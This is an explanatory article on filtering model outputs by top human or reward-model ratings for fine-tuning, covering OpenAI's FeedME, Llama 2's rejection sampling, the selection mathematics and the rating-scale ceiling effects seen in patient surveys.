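# What filtering for top-rated outputs selects for in preference-based training

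## What is top-rated filtering, and who has used it?

Top-rated filtering is a method of training a language model on human judgement. Raters score outputs, the developer discards those below the highest rating (or some other high cut-off), and the model learns to imitate the rest. OpenAI trained several of the models it sold in 2022 this way. Similar methods are still common in post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant, though in recent accounts software does most of the scoring.

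### Outputs, ratings and rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole output y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

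Because the model samples each token, the same prompt yields different outputs on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ. When it is near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token; at higher values, it picks unlikely tokens more often. Filtering depends on this variation because a rater cannot choose among identical answers.

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model to reproduce example outputs by making each token of an example more probable, given the tokens before it. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the calculation is the same as in the original training on raw text, except that developers leave out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. The examples may be demonstrations written by people or outputs from a model. In either case,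 the procedure cannot mark an example as bad, and by default it treats every example the same way.

People mainly judge outputs by rating them or comparing them. In a rating, a person scores one output on a scale. Lambert's example runs from 1, "very poor", to 5, for an answer that is correct, clear and notably helpful. The highest category on such a scale is the top box, and the share of ratings in that category is the top-box score. In a pairwise comparison, a person picks the better of two outputs to the same prompt and sometimes says how much better it is. Comparisons only rank outputs to the same prompt, whereas ratings place outputs as different as a poem and a tax calculation on a single scale. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on relative judgements and collect ratings, if at all, as supplementary information.

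Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers often use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score an output. The usual design gives each output a number r and assumes that a rater prefers output 1 to output 2 with probability

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an output that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the differences between scores affect these predictions, so a reward model of this kind has no natural equivalent of a 7 out of 7. A developer who filters with one therefore usually takes the best output in a batch.

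Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors also ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt across 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. In the last step, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. A low score in this step pushes the model away from the answer that earned it, which filtering does not do.

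### The filtering recipe

Top-rated filtering keeps the rating and drops the reinforcement learning. One round goes as follows.

1. The developer picks a set of prompts and has a model, the starting model, produce one or more outputs for each.
2. People, a reward model or an automatic checker score the outputs.
3. The developer keeps the outputs with the top scores. The share that survives is the retention rate.
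4. Supervised fine-tuning on the survivors produces a new model.
5. The new model can serve as the starting model for another round.

Engineers call the fourth step rejection-sampling fine-tuning, whether the outputs were kept for reaching a fixed score or for scoring higher than the others. The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling means drawing samples from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding some until the rest resemble samples from a harder one. Lambert calls it "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" for tuning models to preferences. He reports that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt, commonly at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, and some developers draw from several models instead of only the one they plan to train.

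Step 3 involves an unstated choice that affects what the model is trained on. An absolute cut-off on human ratings keeps every output that meets it, regardless of the prompt. If the cut-off is 7, three answers to an easy question that each score 7 are all kept, while a hard question with no answer scoring at least 7 drops out of the training data.

Best-of-n takes n outputs to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, which in practice nearly always comes from a reward model. Every prompt stays in the data, though its best output may be mediocre. (Developers also use best-of-n without any training, to show the user the best of several drafts.) Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four outputs each, with reward model scores ranging from 0.2 to 0.9. Taking the best output per prompt keeps five of the twenty, with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five best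 overall keeps two outputs from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best output scored only 0.6. An absolute cut-off at 0.7 would keep the same five as the overall ranking. All three rules keep 25% of the outputs, but the overall ranking and the cut-off drop one of the five prompts.

A filter on users' likes relies on ordinary users instead of hired raters. When someone talking to a chatbot gives an answer a thumbs-up or a love reaction, the developer keeps that answer. The filter discards every other answer, whether it annoyed the user or the user just didn't bother to react.

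### FeedME, and a mistaken identity

The clearest use of an absolute cut-off on human ratings was OpenAI's FeedME. OpenAI described the method in its model index for researchers, a web page that appeared in October 2022 and has since gone offline. According to the index, FeedME was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human labellers had rated 7/7 for overall quality. The samples came from a mix of earlier models. The index listed text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and the smaller text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001 as FeedME models. OpenAI did not publish how many samples its labellers rated or how many got a 7, so the share kept is unknown.

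In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues also had labellers rate the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7, but they used these ratings to evaluate finished models and trained the reward model on rankings. FeedME used the top rating on such a scale to select responses for the training data.

For most of 2022, outsiders did not know this. OpenAI announced its instruction-following models in January of that year, the InstructGPT paper described reinforcement learning, and the models on sale had the same name. A side note to the announcement said that the deployed versions used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" training method, which OpenAI promised to describe later. Few readers seem to have noticed. One researcher, who wrote an essay blaming RLHF for text-davinci-002's narrow range of outputs, discussed the matter with dozens of people over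 several months before learning that the model was not trained with RLHF. The researcher then had to retitle the essay.

People still dispute whether OpenAI deceived anyone. In the online discussion *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, one participant called it a definitive case of lying about research. Another answered that OpenAI had never explicitly equated text-davinci-002 with the InstructGPT of the paper, but conceded that only a very careful reader would notice and that the company, unlike individual researchers, did little to clear up the confusion. Someone replied with a challenge to name one person who had read the documentation correctly between January and October 2022. The side note makes it hard to argue that OpenAI lied outright, but it omitted the one fact that mattered, and using one name for two differently trained sets of models encouraged readers to confuse them.

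OpenAI's next model in the series, text-davinci-003, did use PPO against a reward model. Scale AI, a data-labelling company through which OpenAI had hired some of its contractors, made the same distinction in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, which describes text-davinci-002 as the result of supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and "highly scored model samples". Findings about text-davinci-002 that research from that period classed as reinforcement learning are therefore findings about filtered fine-tuning. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes close to comparing the two methods, but OpenAI warned that its models might also differ in training data.

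### Llama 2

Meta's Llama 2 is the best-documented early case of best-of-n with a reward model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, chose one and marked how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta gathered more than a million such comparisons and trained two reward models on them, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Human judgement affected the filter only through these models, because nobody rated the outputs that later went into fine-tuning. The helpfulness model was much more accurate when annotators had a clear preference. On Meta's own helpfulness test, it agreed with them on 80.7% of the pairs marked "significantly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure".

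In each round, Meta sampled K answers per prompt from its most recent model, scored them with its best reward model at the time, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answers. The gap between the best and median scores widened as K grew, and Touvron and colleagues interpreted that gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answers. Meta sampled only from its largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on that model's selected answers. It named the successive versions RLHF-V1 to V5, but until V4 it trained the language model only by fine-tuning on selected answers, a method called rejection sampling. After that, it also ran PPO on the filtered model.

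Up to V3, Meta trained each version only on samples from the version before it. V3 improved overall but was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds to the pool. Touvron and colleagues wrote that this addressed the problem and improved performance considerably, but they gave no figures, and they noticed the loss of rhyme by reading outputs rather than by measuring it.

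### Who does the scoring now

Current developers filter heavily, and people seldom do the scoring. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a paper on a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, describes a pipeline that matches the scorer to the task. To train a single general model, Z.ai sampled responses from several specialised ones. It first removed repetitive, truncated and badly formatted samples. It then checked correctness where a question had an objective answer, and used reward models to filter responses to subjective questions. For tasks in which the model used tools over many steps, several AI judges decided whether it had finished the job, and Z.ai kept only the successful attempts.

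*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for robots and other physical agents whose training used rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage produced four lines of reasoning per question, and an answer had to reach a task-specific threshold on the same automatic check that had supplied the reward. About a million examples passed this filter and two others. The developers then restarted training from a clean earlier checkpoint, so the selected text carried over to the second stage but the model that wrote it did not. They call the sampling best-of-N, but the correctness filter is an absolute cut-off, so a question can contribute several examples or none.

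For the fine-tuning stage described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American lab Reflection kept its own model's outputs only if they had earned the full reward and passed a set of graders, which were also models. It kept at most three examples per task.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports a rare controlled test of this kind of filter. A strong in-house model wrote whole software repositories from specifications, then scored the results. Fine-tuning on the 9,139 attempts that scored 8 or more raised a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, from 11.41 to 23.52 on a coding test. An equally large random sample of attempts filtered only by simple rule-based checks raised it to 21.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating a stronger model, and the scoring added about two points. Training on all 19,050 rule-checked attempts reached a peak of 24.75, so discarding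 half of the data already collected was not clearly worth it.

People now tend to contribute to filtering indirectly, by supplying comparisons for reward models. Even that role is shrinking in some cases. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning rather than filtering, reports that its developers dropped conventional reward models for tasks without a checkable answer. Instead, the language model grades attempts itself using written criteria, and the developers needed only a small set of human annotations.

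## How does keeping only top-rated outputs change what a model learns?

Bayes' rule gives the make-up of the data that top-rated filtering leaves for training:

q(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) × P(top | x, y) / a

The left-hand side is the share of the retained data made up of prompt x with output y. On the right, p(x) is how often prompt x occurs in the developer's set, and p(y | x) is how often the starting model answers it with y. P(top | x, y) is the chance that a rater gives that answer the top rating, which is a probability because two raters, or one rater on two days, may score the same text differently. The retention rate a is the sum of the numerator over all prompts and outputs, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1.

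Because the three factors multiply, an answer the starting model never writes cannot enter the data, however highly people would have rated it. A common answer that seldom gets a 7 can outnumber a rare one that nearly always does. Raters' opinions of an answer affect the data only through its chance of getting a 7.

For a single prompt the formula becomes

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × P(top | x, y) / a(x),

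where a(x) is the share of answers to that prompt that pass. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, use the same expression for mathematics answers that a checker marks right or wrong. An answer gains ground if its chance of passing is above the average for its prompt, and loses ground otherwise. The same holds for any trait that answers share, such as length or a friendly opening, whether or not the trait is the reason for the rating.

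Fine-tuning then moves the model's output distribution towards q. As Patel (2025) explains in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, training minimises the average −log(probability) of the tokens in the examples. That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so a model that fit the data perfectly would produce each answer with probability q(y | x).

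### An example with three kinds of output

In an example with invented numbers, a model gives three kinds of answer to one prompt, and only answers rated 7, the top rating, are kept. Cautious answers make up 50% of the model's output, and 10% of raters give them a 7. Chatty answers make up 30% and get a 7 from 30% of raters, while bold answers make up 20% and get a 7 from 60%. The cautious, chatty and bold answers that pass are therefore 5%, 9% and 12% of the original output, or 26% in total. This makes the retained data about 19% cautious, 35% chatty and 46% bold, so bold answers go from the least common kind to the most common.

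Whether the answers have improved depends on the ratings below 7. Suppose that when answers fall short of a 7, cautious ones get a 6, chatty ones a 5, and bold ones a 2, because bold answers are badly wrong when they are wrong. The table follows a perfect imitator through three rounds with the same raters.

| | Chance of a 7 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 50% | 19% | 5% | 1% |
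| Chatty | 30% | 30% | 35% | 26% | 16% |
| Bold | 60% | 20% | 46% | 69% | 83% |
| Share of 7s | | 26% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| Mean rating | | 5.73 | 5.42 | 5.21 | 5.10 |

Filtering doubles the share of 7s, the top rating, while the mean rating falls. The filter is working correctly, because it selects only for the chance of a top rating. If the kinds of answer that earn the most 7s also have the highest mean rating, filtering raises both the share of 7s and the mean.

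### How far one round can move the model

Researchers usually measure the distance between two models by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt it is

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y | x) × log[q(y | x) / p(y | x)],

summed over all outputs, with natural logarithms. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model favours outputs that were improbable under the old one.

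For a filter, the ratio inside the logarithm is P(top | x, y) / a(x). A probability cannot exceed 1, so one round cannot make any output more than 1/a(x) times as likely as before, and the divergence is at most log(1/a(x)). The divergence reaches this maximum only if every answer the filter keeps was certain to pass. In the example, the maximum is log(1/0.26), or 1.35, but the divergence is 0.25 because all three kinds of answer sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

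Best-of-n has a different ceiling. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, start from the exact distribution. Let F(y) be the chance that a random output scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, y wins a batch of n with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, since all n draws must score no higher than y and at least one must be y itself. From this they prove that the divergence from the starting model is at most

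log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100.

Many earlier papers used that expression as the exact value of the divergence. Beirami and colleagues refute this with a model that has only two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, which gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, but the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that n draws almost never contain a repeat, as with long free-form answers.

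Keeping one output in four can change a model by different amounts, depending on how the output is chosen. A cut-off that admits exactly the best quarter of a model's answers to a prompt moves the model by log 4, or 1.39. Best-of-4 moves it by no more than 0.64, because it keeps the best answer from a poor batch and may reject a good answer from a strong one. Human ratings are less consistent than an exact cut-off, so a real filter moves the model by less than 1.39, possibly much less. The maximum shift from best-of-n is the same for every prompt, but the maximum for a filter rises as fewer answers pass, from 0.11 where 90% pass to 0.51 where 60% do and 3.0 where 5% do.

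### Repeated rounds

If the filtered model becomes the starting model for another round, the developer multiplies by P(top | x, y) again. After k rounds,

p_k(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × P(top | x, y)^k,

where ∝ means "proportional to". In the example, a bold answer is six times as likely to get a 7 as a cautious one, so each round multiplies the ratio of bold to cautious answers by six. It goes from 0.4 to 2.4, 14.4 and 86.4. Much smaller advantages add up too: an answer with a 55% chance of passing gains 10% per round on one with a 50% chance, and after ten rounds the ratio between them has grown 2.6-fold.

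The formula for k rounds of filtering is also a solution to RLHF. RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, and the distribution that maximises this is proportional to p(y | x) × e^(r/β), where r is the reward. Setting r = log P(top | x, y) and β = 1/k gives the filtering formula. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), a paper on image generators, states that if a developer accepts each sample with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward, the accepted samples follow the RLHF solution exactly. Filtering therefore acts like RLHF with the logarithm of the pass probability as its reward and a KL penalty that weakens with every round, even though nobody specifies a reward and the method has no explicit penalty.

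Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out where this process ends in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, people choose one of K outputs with probabilities proportional to e^r, and the next model trains only on the chosen outputs. One round can make an output at most K times as likely, and when K is large, t rounds are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t. If rewards have an upper limit and the original model sometimes produces outputs with the highest reward, the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so progress is fastest while rewards still vary widely. The variance then shrinks to zero, and the model converges to producing only the highest-reward outputs, in the same relative proportions as in the original model. In the example, the share of bold answers would approach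 100%.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theorem with an image generator and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely a picture was to show an aeroplane, the model ended up producing little besides aeroplanes. Another run used the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. That reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes grew steadily more uneven. When the researchers mixed kept pictures with real ones at a ratio of one to two, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

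The power formula and the theorem both assume perfect imitation, which requires unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match any distribution. In a finite sample, rare kinds of answer can disappear by chance. If one kind makes up 1% of the answers that pass and the developer keeps 100 answers, there is a 37% chance that none of them is of that kind. Later rounds then have few or no such answers to select. Real fine-tuning may also stop well short of matching the retained data, which makes the model change more slowly.

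Both results also assume that raters' tastes never change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead lets people's tastes drift towards whatever the latest model produces. The final mix of outputs then depends on the starting mix. An output that starts with a large enough share, and is close enough to what people already like, can take over completely because people come to prefer what they see most. With fixed tastes, a better-liked output would overtake it from any positive starting share. If a large enough proportion of fixed reference data is added in every round, the model reaches the same stable mix from any start. The paper assumes the speed and direction of the drift, so the result shows what could happen if raters adapt but doesn't establish how much they do.

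### The prompts shift too

Adding up the selection formula over all outputs to a prompt gives the prompt's share of the retained data:

q(x) = p(x) × a(x) / a

Keeping only top-rated outputs gives more weight in the training data to prompts that often produce top-rated answers. If a developer samples equally from an easy prompt with a 60% pass rate and a hard one with a 5% pass rate, about 92% of the retained answers will come from the easy prompt. With only four answers per prompt, the hard prompt has an 81% chance of having no answers retained. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives the same weighting for the training objective itself, in which each question counts in proportion to how often the model that generated the data answers it correctly.

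Mathematics offers the clearest measurements, because a program can check the answers and people have graded the questions by difficulty. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined part of MetaMathQA, a training set whose developers had sampled answers from GPT-3.5 and kept the correct ones. The questions came from MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. The hardest level was the largest group in the original set, but 51.1% of its questions had no correct answer to keep, and it supplied only 10.5% of the answers in the filtered data. Lack of ability was only part of the reason, because when Tong and colleagues drew more than 100 answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, it answered at least 90% of a sample of MATH questions correctly at least once.

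One experiment tested whether the shift towards easy questions matters by comparing two training sets of about 590,000 examples, both generated with the same model. The first set sampled every question equally often, while the second kept sampling until harder questions had more correct answers than easier ones. Llama3-8B scored 39.7% on MATH after training on the first set and 46.6% after training on the second. On GSM8K, a set of much easier word problems, it scored 81.7% and 81.1%. A model with extensive mathematical pretraining gained less than a point on MATH from the same change. Losing hard prompts therefore hurts performance most when the test questions are hard and the model has not yet learned to solve them.

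Repeated filtering makes the imbalance worse. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) trained four models in rounds on their own correct answers and found that solutions to difficult questions dwindled over successive rounds. The models stopped improving after the third round. Supplying a reference solution for each question that a model had failed on every attempt raised performance, which suggests that the missing questions were part of the reason improvement stopped. The models' correct answers were also shorter and more predictable than the human-written solutions in the original data, but that difference combines the effect of filtering with the effect of having a model write the answers.

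How much the shift affects training depends on how the developer counts accepted answers. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) analyse training in which answers either pass or fail. If every accepted answer counts equally, training raises the average pass rate across prompts. If the developer samples each prompt until it has a fixed number of accepted answers, training raises the average logarithm of the pass rate, so an improvement from 1% to 2% on a hard prompt counts as much as one from 50% to 100% on an easy prompt. A model flexible enough to learn every prompt perfectly would reach the same optimum either way. For real models, the weighting affects how training proceeds, though Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm.

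When people rate the outputs, a prompt can have a low pass rate because it is difficult or because the correct answer is unwelcome. A request for a wedding toast can easily produce an answer that delights the reader. But if someone asks whether their insurer has to pay and the honest answer is no, few answers may get the top rating even if all of them are correct. Keeping only top-rated outputs would then leave the model with many examples of toasts and few of how to give bad news.

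### What the filter throws away

A cut-off reduces a seven-point scale to two outcomes, keep or discard. Suppose a filter keeps only answers rated 7, and two kinds of answer each get a 7 from 20% of raters. The remaining raters give one kind a 6 because it is a little dull and the other a 1 because it is insulting. The filter keeps both kinds at the same rate, so the ratio between them doesn't change, however many rounds the developer runs.

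Rejected answers become less likely only because probabilities must add up to 1, so making the kept answers more likely lowers the total probability of all the others. The training data look the same whether an answer was rejected fifty times or the starting model happened not to produce it, whereas RLHF uses low scores in training.

In theory the rejected answers are redundant. Chen and colleagues note that the starting model is a weighted average of two distributions, one for the answers that pass and one for those that fail:

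p(y | x) = a(x) × q(y | x) + (1 − a(x)) × q⁻(y | x)

Anyone who knew the starting model, the pass rate and the distribution of passing answers exactly could therefore calculate q⁻, the distribution of failures. Chen and colleagues even prove that, with unlimited data, a model could learn the correct target from the failures alone. A developer with a handful of answers per prompt is far from that ideal, and there the failures do add information. (The differences between a 6 and a 1 are lost even in the ideal case, because the equation contains only passes and failures.)

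To measure what is lost by discarding wrong answers, the researchers fine-tuned two models on mathematics questions in repeated rounds, once on correct answers only and once with a method that also uses the wrong ones. Averaged over six tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.3 without the wrong answers and 51.7 with them. The 32-billion-parameter model started at 29.6 and reached 52.8 without them and 59.2 with them, so correct answers alone accounted for nearly 80% of the larger gain. Training on correct answers alone also tended to reduce entropy, a measure of how varied the model's token choices are, whereas the method that used wrong answers increased it.

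*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) observes that leaving out failures also keeps training stable, because an objective built only from positive examples has an upper limit, whereas pushing probabilities down without limit can ruin a model. But the trained model stays closer to the one that produced the data, so the developer has to generate and score new outputs sooner.

A rejected answer may also contain much that is worth imitating. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 worked solutions with wrong final answers. The model scored 41.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 52.8% for the same model trained on correct solutions to the same questions and 10.0% for a standard instruction-tuned version. The solutions came from a public dataset built with R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, so much of the gain probably came from imitating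 a stronger model. Even so, training on solutions that a correctness filter would have removed gave most of the benefit of training on correct ones, because a solution can go wrong at one step and be sound at the others.

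## What happens when most outputs already get the top score?

Raters on a scale of 1 to 7 give a 7 to everything they consider good enough for a 7, including outputs that are far better than that. If t is the quality at which an output just earns the top rating, then

rating = 7 whenever quality ≥ t,

and an output barely above t looks the same in the data as the best one the model has ever written. Statisticians call this censoring. Al Salman, Kopp and colleagues (2020), in *What Are the Priming and Ceiling Effects of One Experience Measure on Another?*, compare it to losing all the variation in the top end of a bell curve. When so many outputs get the top rating that the scale no longer separates them, the scale is saturated, which survey researchers call a ceiling effect.

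Researchers disagree about how many top scores make a ceiling effect. One common limit is 15% of respondents giving the top score, while some researchers use the term only when about half choose one of the top two scores. Filtering has no such threshold, because every increase in the share of 7s weakens the selection a little.

### How often surveys reach the ceiling

Hospitals have measured how often people give the top score more thoroughly than AI developers have. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs a patient survey called the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS). CMS's *HCAHPS Survey Individual Question Top-Box Scores* (2026) gives national averages from the April 2026 public report, for patients who left hospital between July 2024 and June 2025. The top-box score, the percentage of patients who chose the most positive answer,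 was 86% for nurses' courtesy and respect, 77% for how well nurses listened, and 49% for explaining the side effects of medicines. It was 75% or more on nine of the ten questions. In a smaller Croatian survey, *Patient Satisfaction with Process-Related Aspects of Outpatient Physiotherapy Care* (2026), between 64% and 91% of patients chose the highest of five categories, depending on the question.

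CMS defends top-box scoring in its *Response to Comments* (2023). One commenter had asked it to score the overall hospital rating by its mean instead of by the share of 9s and 10s. CMS answered that its testing had shown top-box scores to be the most useful kind for consumers comparing and choosing hospitals. Another commenter asked for mean scores because they reflect all patients, not just those who chose a particular answer. CMS has published means since 2013, in a downloadable database and in reports to the hospitals, and describes them as more granular. A patient choosing a hospital may want one simple figure, but a hospital trying to improve needs to know whether its other patients were slightly or badly disappointed. A developer who trains only on top-rated outputs loses the same kind of information about how far the other outputs fell short.

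Top-box scores can still distinguish hospitals when most patients give the best answer, because each hospital has many patients. With 300 surveys each, a hospital at 92% is clearly ahead of one at 80%. A model's output usually has one rating or a handful, so a developer who sees a 7 has few or no other ratings to average with it.

### Changing the scale

Would better wording or a longer scale help? *A Comparison of 4 Single-Question Measures of Patient Satisfaction* (Kleiss, Kortlever et al., 2020) randomly assigned 258 orthopaedic patients to one of four ways of answering "How helpful was this visit?"

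| Format | Patients | Share at the maximum | Mean, rescaled to 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10, with five labels | 62 | 21% | 8.3 |
| Five labelled points, no numbers | 70 | 20% | 8.3 |
| Slider from 0 to 100, numbers visible | 67 | 34% | 8.9 |
| Slider from 0 to 100, numbers hidden | 59 | 12% | 8.3 |

Going from five points to eleven made no difference, and the slider with visible numbers did worst despite having about a hundred positions. Perhaps people who can see the numbers like to choose 100. But the groups were small, and the gap between 12% and 21% is only 7 patients against 13, which could easily be chance. Only the 34% stands out. The paper is also inconsistent about how many labels the numbered slider had, so the sliders may have differed in more than the visible numbers.

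The low ceilings on the first two formats may be partly due to their top label, "One of the most helpful doctor visits I have ever had", which few visits can deserve. The 161 patients studied by Al Salman and colleagues also rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10, but on that scale, 10 meant "completely satisfied, can't imagine a better visit". The median score was 10, so at least half gave the maximum. The same patients were also asked whether they agreed with a series of increasingly extreme statements, the first of which was meant to detect even one small thing that could improve. Those answers, on the same 0-to-10 range, had a lower median of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with 1.1 for the single rating.

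A second randomised trial had less encouraging results. Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Attempts to limit censoring in measures of patient satisfaction*, gave each of 212 orthopaedic patients one of five new scales. Three asked how helpful the visit was, using a scale of 0 to 10, a scale of 0 to 5 in half steps, or a 100-point slider. The other two asked about satisfaction and willingness to recommend, each from 0 to 10. None of the scales removed the ceiling, and the share of patients who gave the top score ranged from 29%, on the 0 to 10 helpfulness scale, to 68%.

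Lengthening a rating scale reduces top scores more when the original scale is very short. Dell-Kuster, Sanjuan and colleagues (*Designing questionnaires*, 2014) had 2,400 patients of a Swiss hospital answer the same five questions twice, once by choosing among three or four phrases and once on a scale of 0 to 10. For questions with three phrases, the share of top answers fell on the longer scale from 80% to 48% for whether nurses gave understandable answers and from 90% to 69% for respect and dignity. For questions with four, it fell only from 73% to 67% for whether patients would return and from 57% to 52% for quality of treatment. Part of the drop may come from layout, since the phrases began with the best answer and the numbers with the worst. The researchers recommend asking about concrete situations instead of general impressions. The HCAHPS figures fit that advice, since the narrow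 question about side effects had the lowest score.

A developer whose raters give too many 7s is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by switching to a 1-to-10 scale. Describing the top category as something rare looks more promising, and Versluijs (2022), in *Psychological factors and patient experiences in musculoskeletal specialty care*, proposes adding more superlative categories. But raters may not like such scales. In *Validation of the PREM-MSZ resulting in the PREM-Q8* (2026), most participants preferred an ordinary 1-to-10 scale to an unbalanced one, even though the ordinary scale tends to produce more top scores.

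Versluijs also compares questionnaires of different lengths. The maximum score went to 29% of patients on a 24-question questionnaire and 20% on an 11-question one, compared with 38% to 46% on three shorter ones. A maximum overall score is harder to reach when it requires the best answer to every question, so a developer could make a filter stricter by having raters score several qualities and keeping only outputs with top marks on all of them.

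### Ratings of language models

Open datasets of human feedback suggest that how close ratings come to the top score depends heavily on the attribute being rated. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people scored a language model's responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Mean helpfulness was 2.79 and mean coherence was 3.30. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset from the same group at Nvidia, used responses from stronger models. Mean helpfulness was then 2.87 and mean coherence was 3.64.

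These means and their standard deviations limit how many top scores there can have been. If every score is a whole number, the share of 4s must lie within these ranges:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Possible share of 4s |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 2.79 | 0.98 | 9–39% |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 31–56% |
| HelpSteer, coherence | 3.30 | 0.77 | 39–55% |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 69–76% |

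Keeping only responses that scored 4 for coherence would have discarded at most about three in ten of the later responses. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness also fell, from 0.63 to 0.50, while the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that when nearly all responses are coherent, helpfulness depends more on factual accuracy. The two datasets also had different prompts and rating procedures, so better models may not account for the whole change.

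OpenAssistant, a dataset written and rated by volunteers, had a mean quality score of 2.57 on the same 0-to-4 range, with a standard deviation of 0.99, so at most 32% of its scores could have been the maximum. Overall quality scores in these collections were therefore less concentrated at the top than scores in the hospital surveys, at least for the models of 2023 and 2024.

The PRISM dataset used a format close to the hidden-number slider. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote prompts and rated responses from up to four models on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying score of 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, so each person was in effect doing best-of-4 by hand. People also used the line very differently. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) found an average gap of 35 points between the highest and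 lowest scores that participants gave the same response to the same prompt, so the highest score one person gives can be well below the highest score another gives.

### What saturation does to selection

Suppose that the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution and that raters make no errors, so the outputs that get a 7 are exactly the best ones. If a share a of outputs gets a 7, the average quality of those outputs, in standard deviations above the model's overall mean, is

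φ(z) / a,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and z is the point with a share a of the curve above it. The table gives this average for a filter that keeps every 7. It also shows how often at least two outputs in a batch of four get a 7, and the average quality of the output chosen by best-of-4 if a random draw settles such ties.

| Share of outputs rated 7 | Keep every 7: mean quality | Two or more 7s in a batch of four | Best-of-4: mean quality |
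|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.06 | 1% | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 5% | 1.02 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 26% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 69% | 0.73 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 95% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 99.6% | 0.19 |

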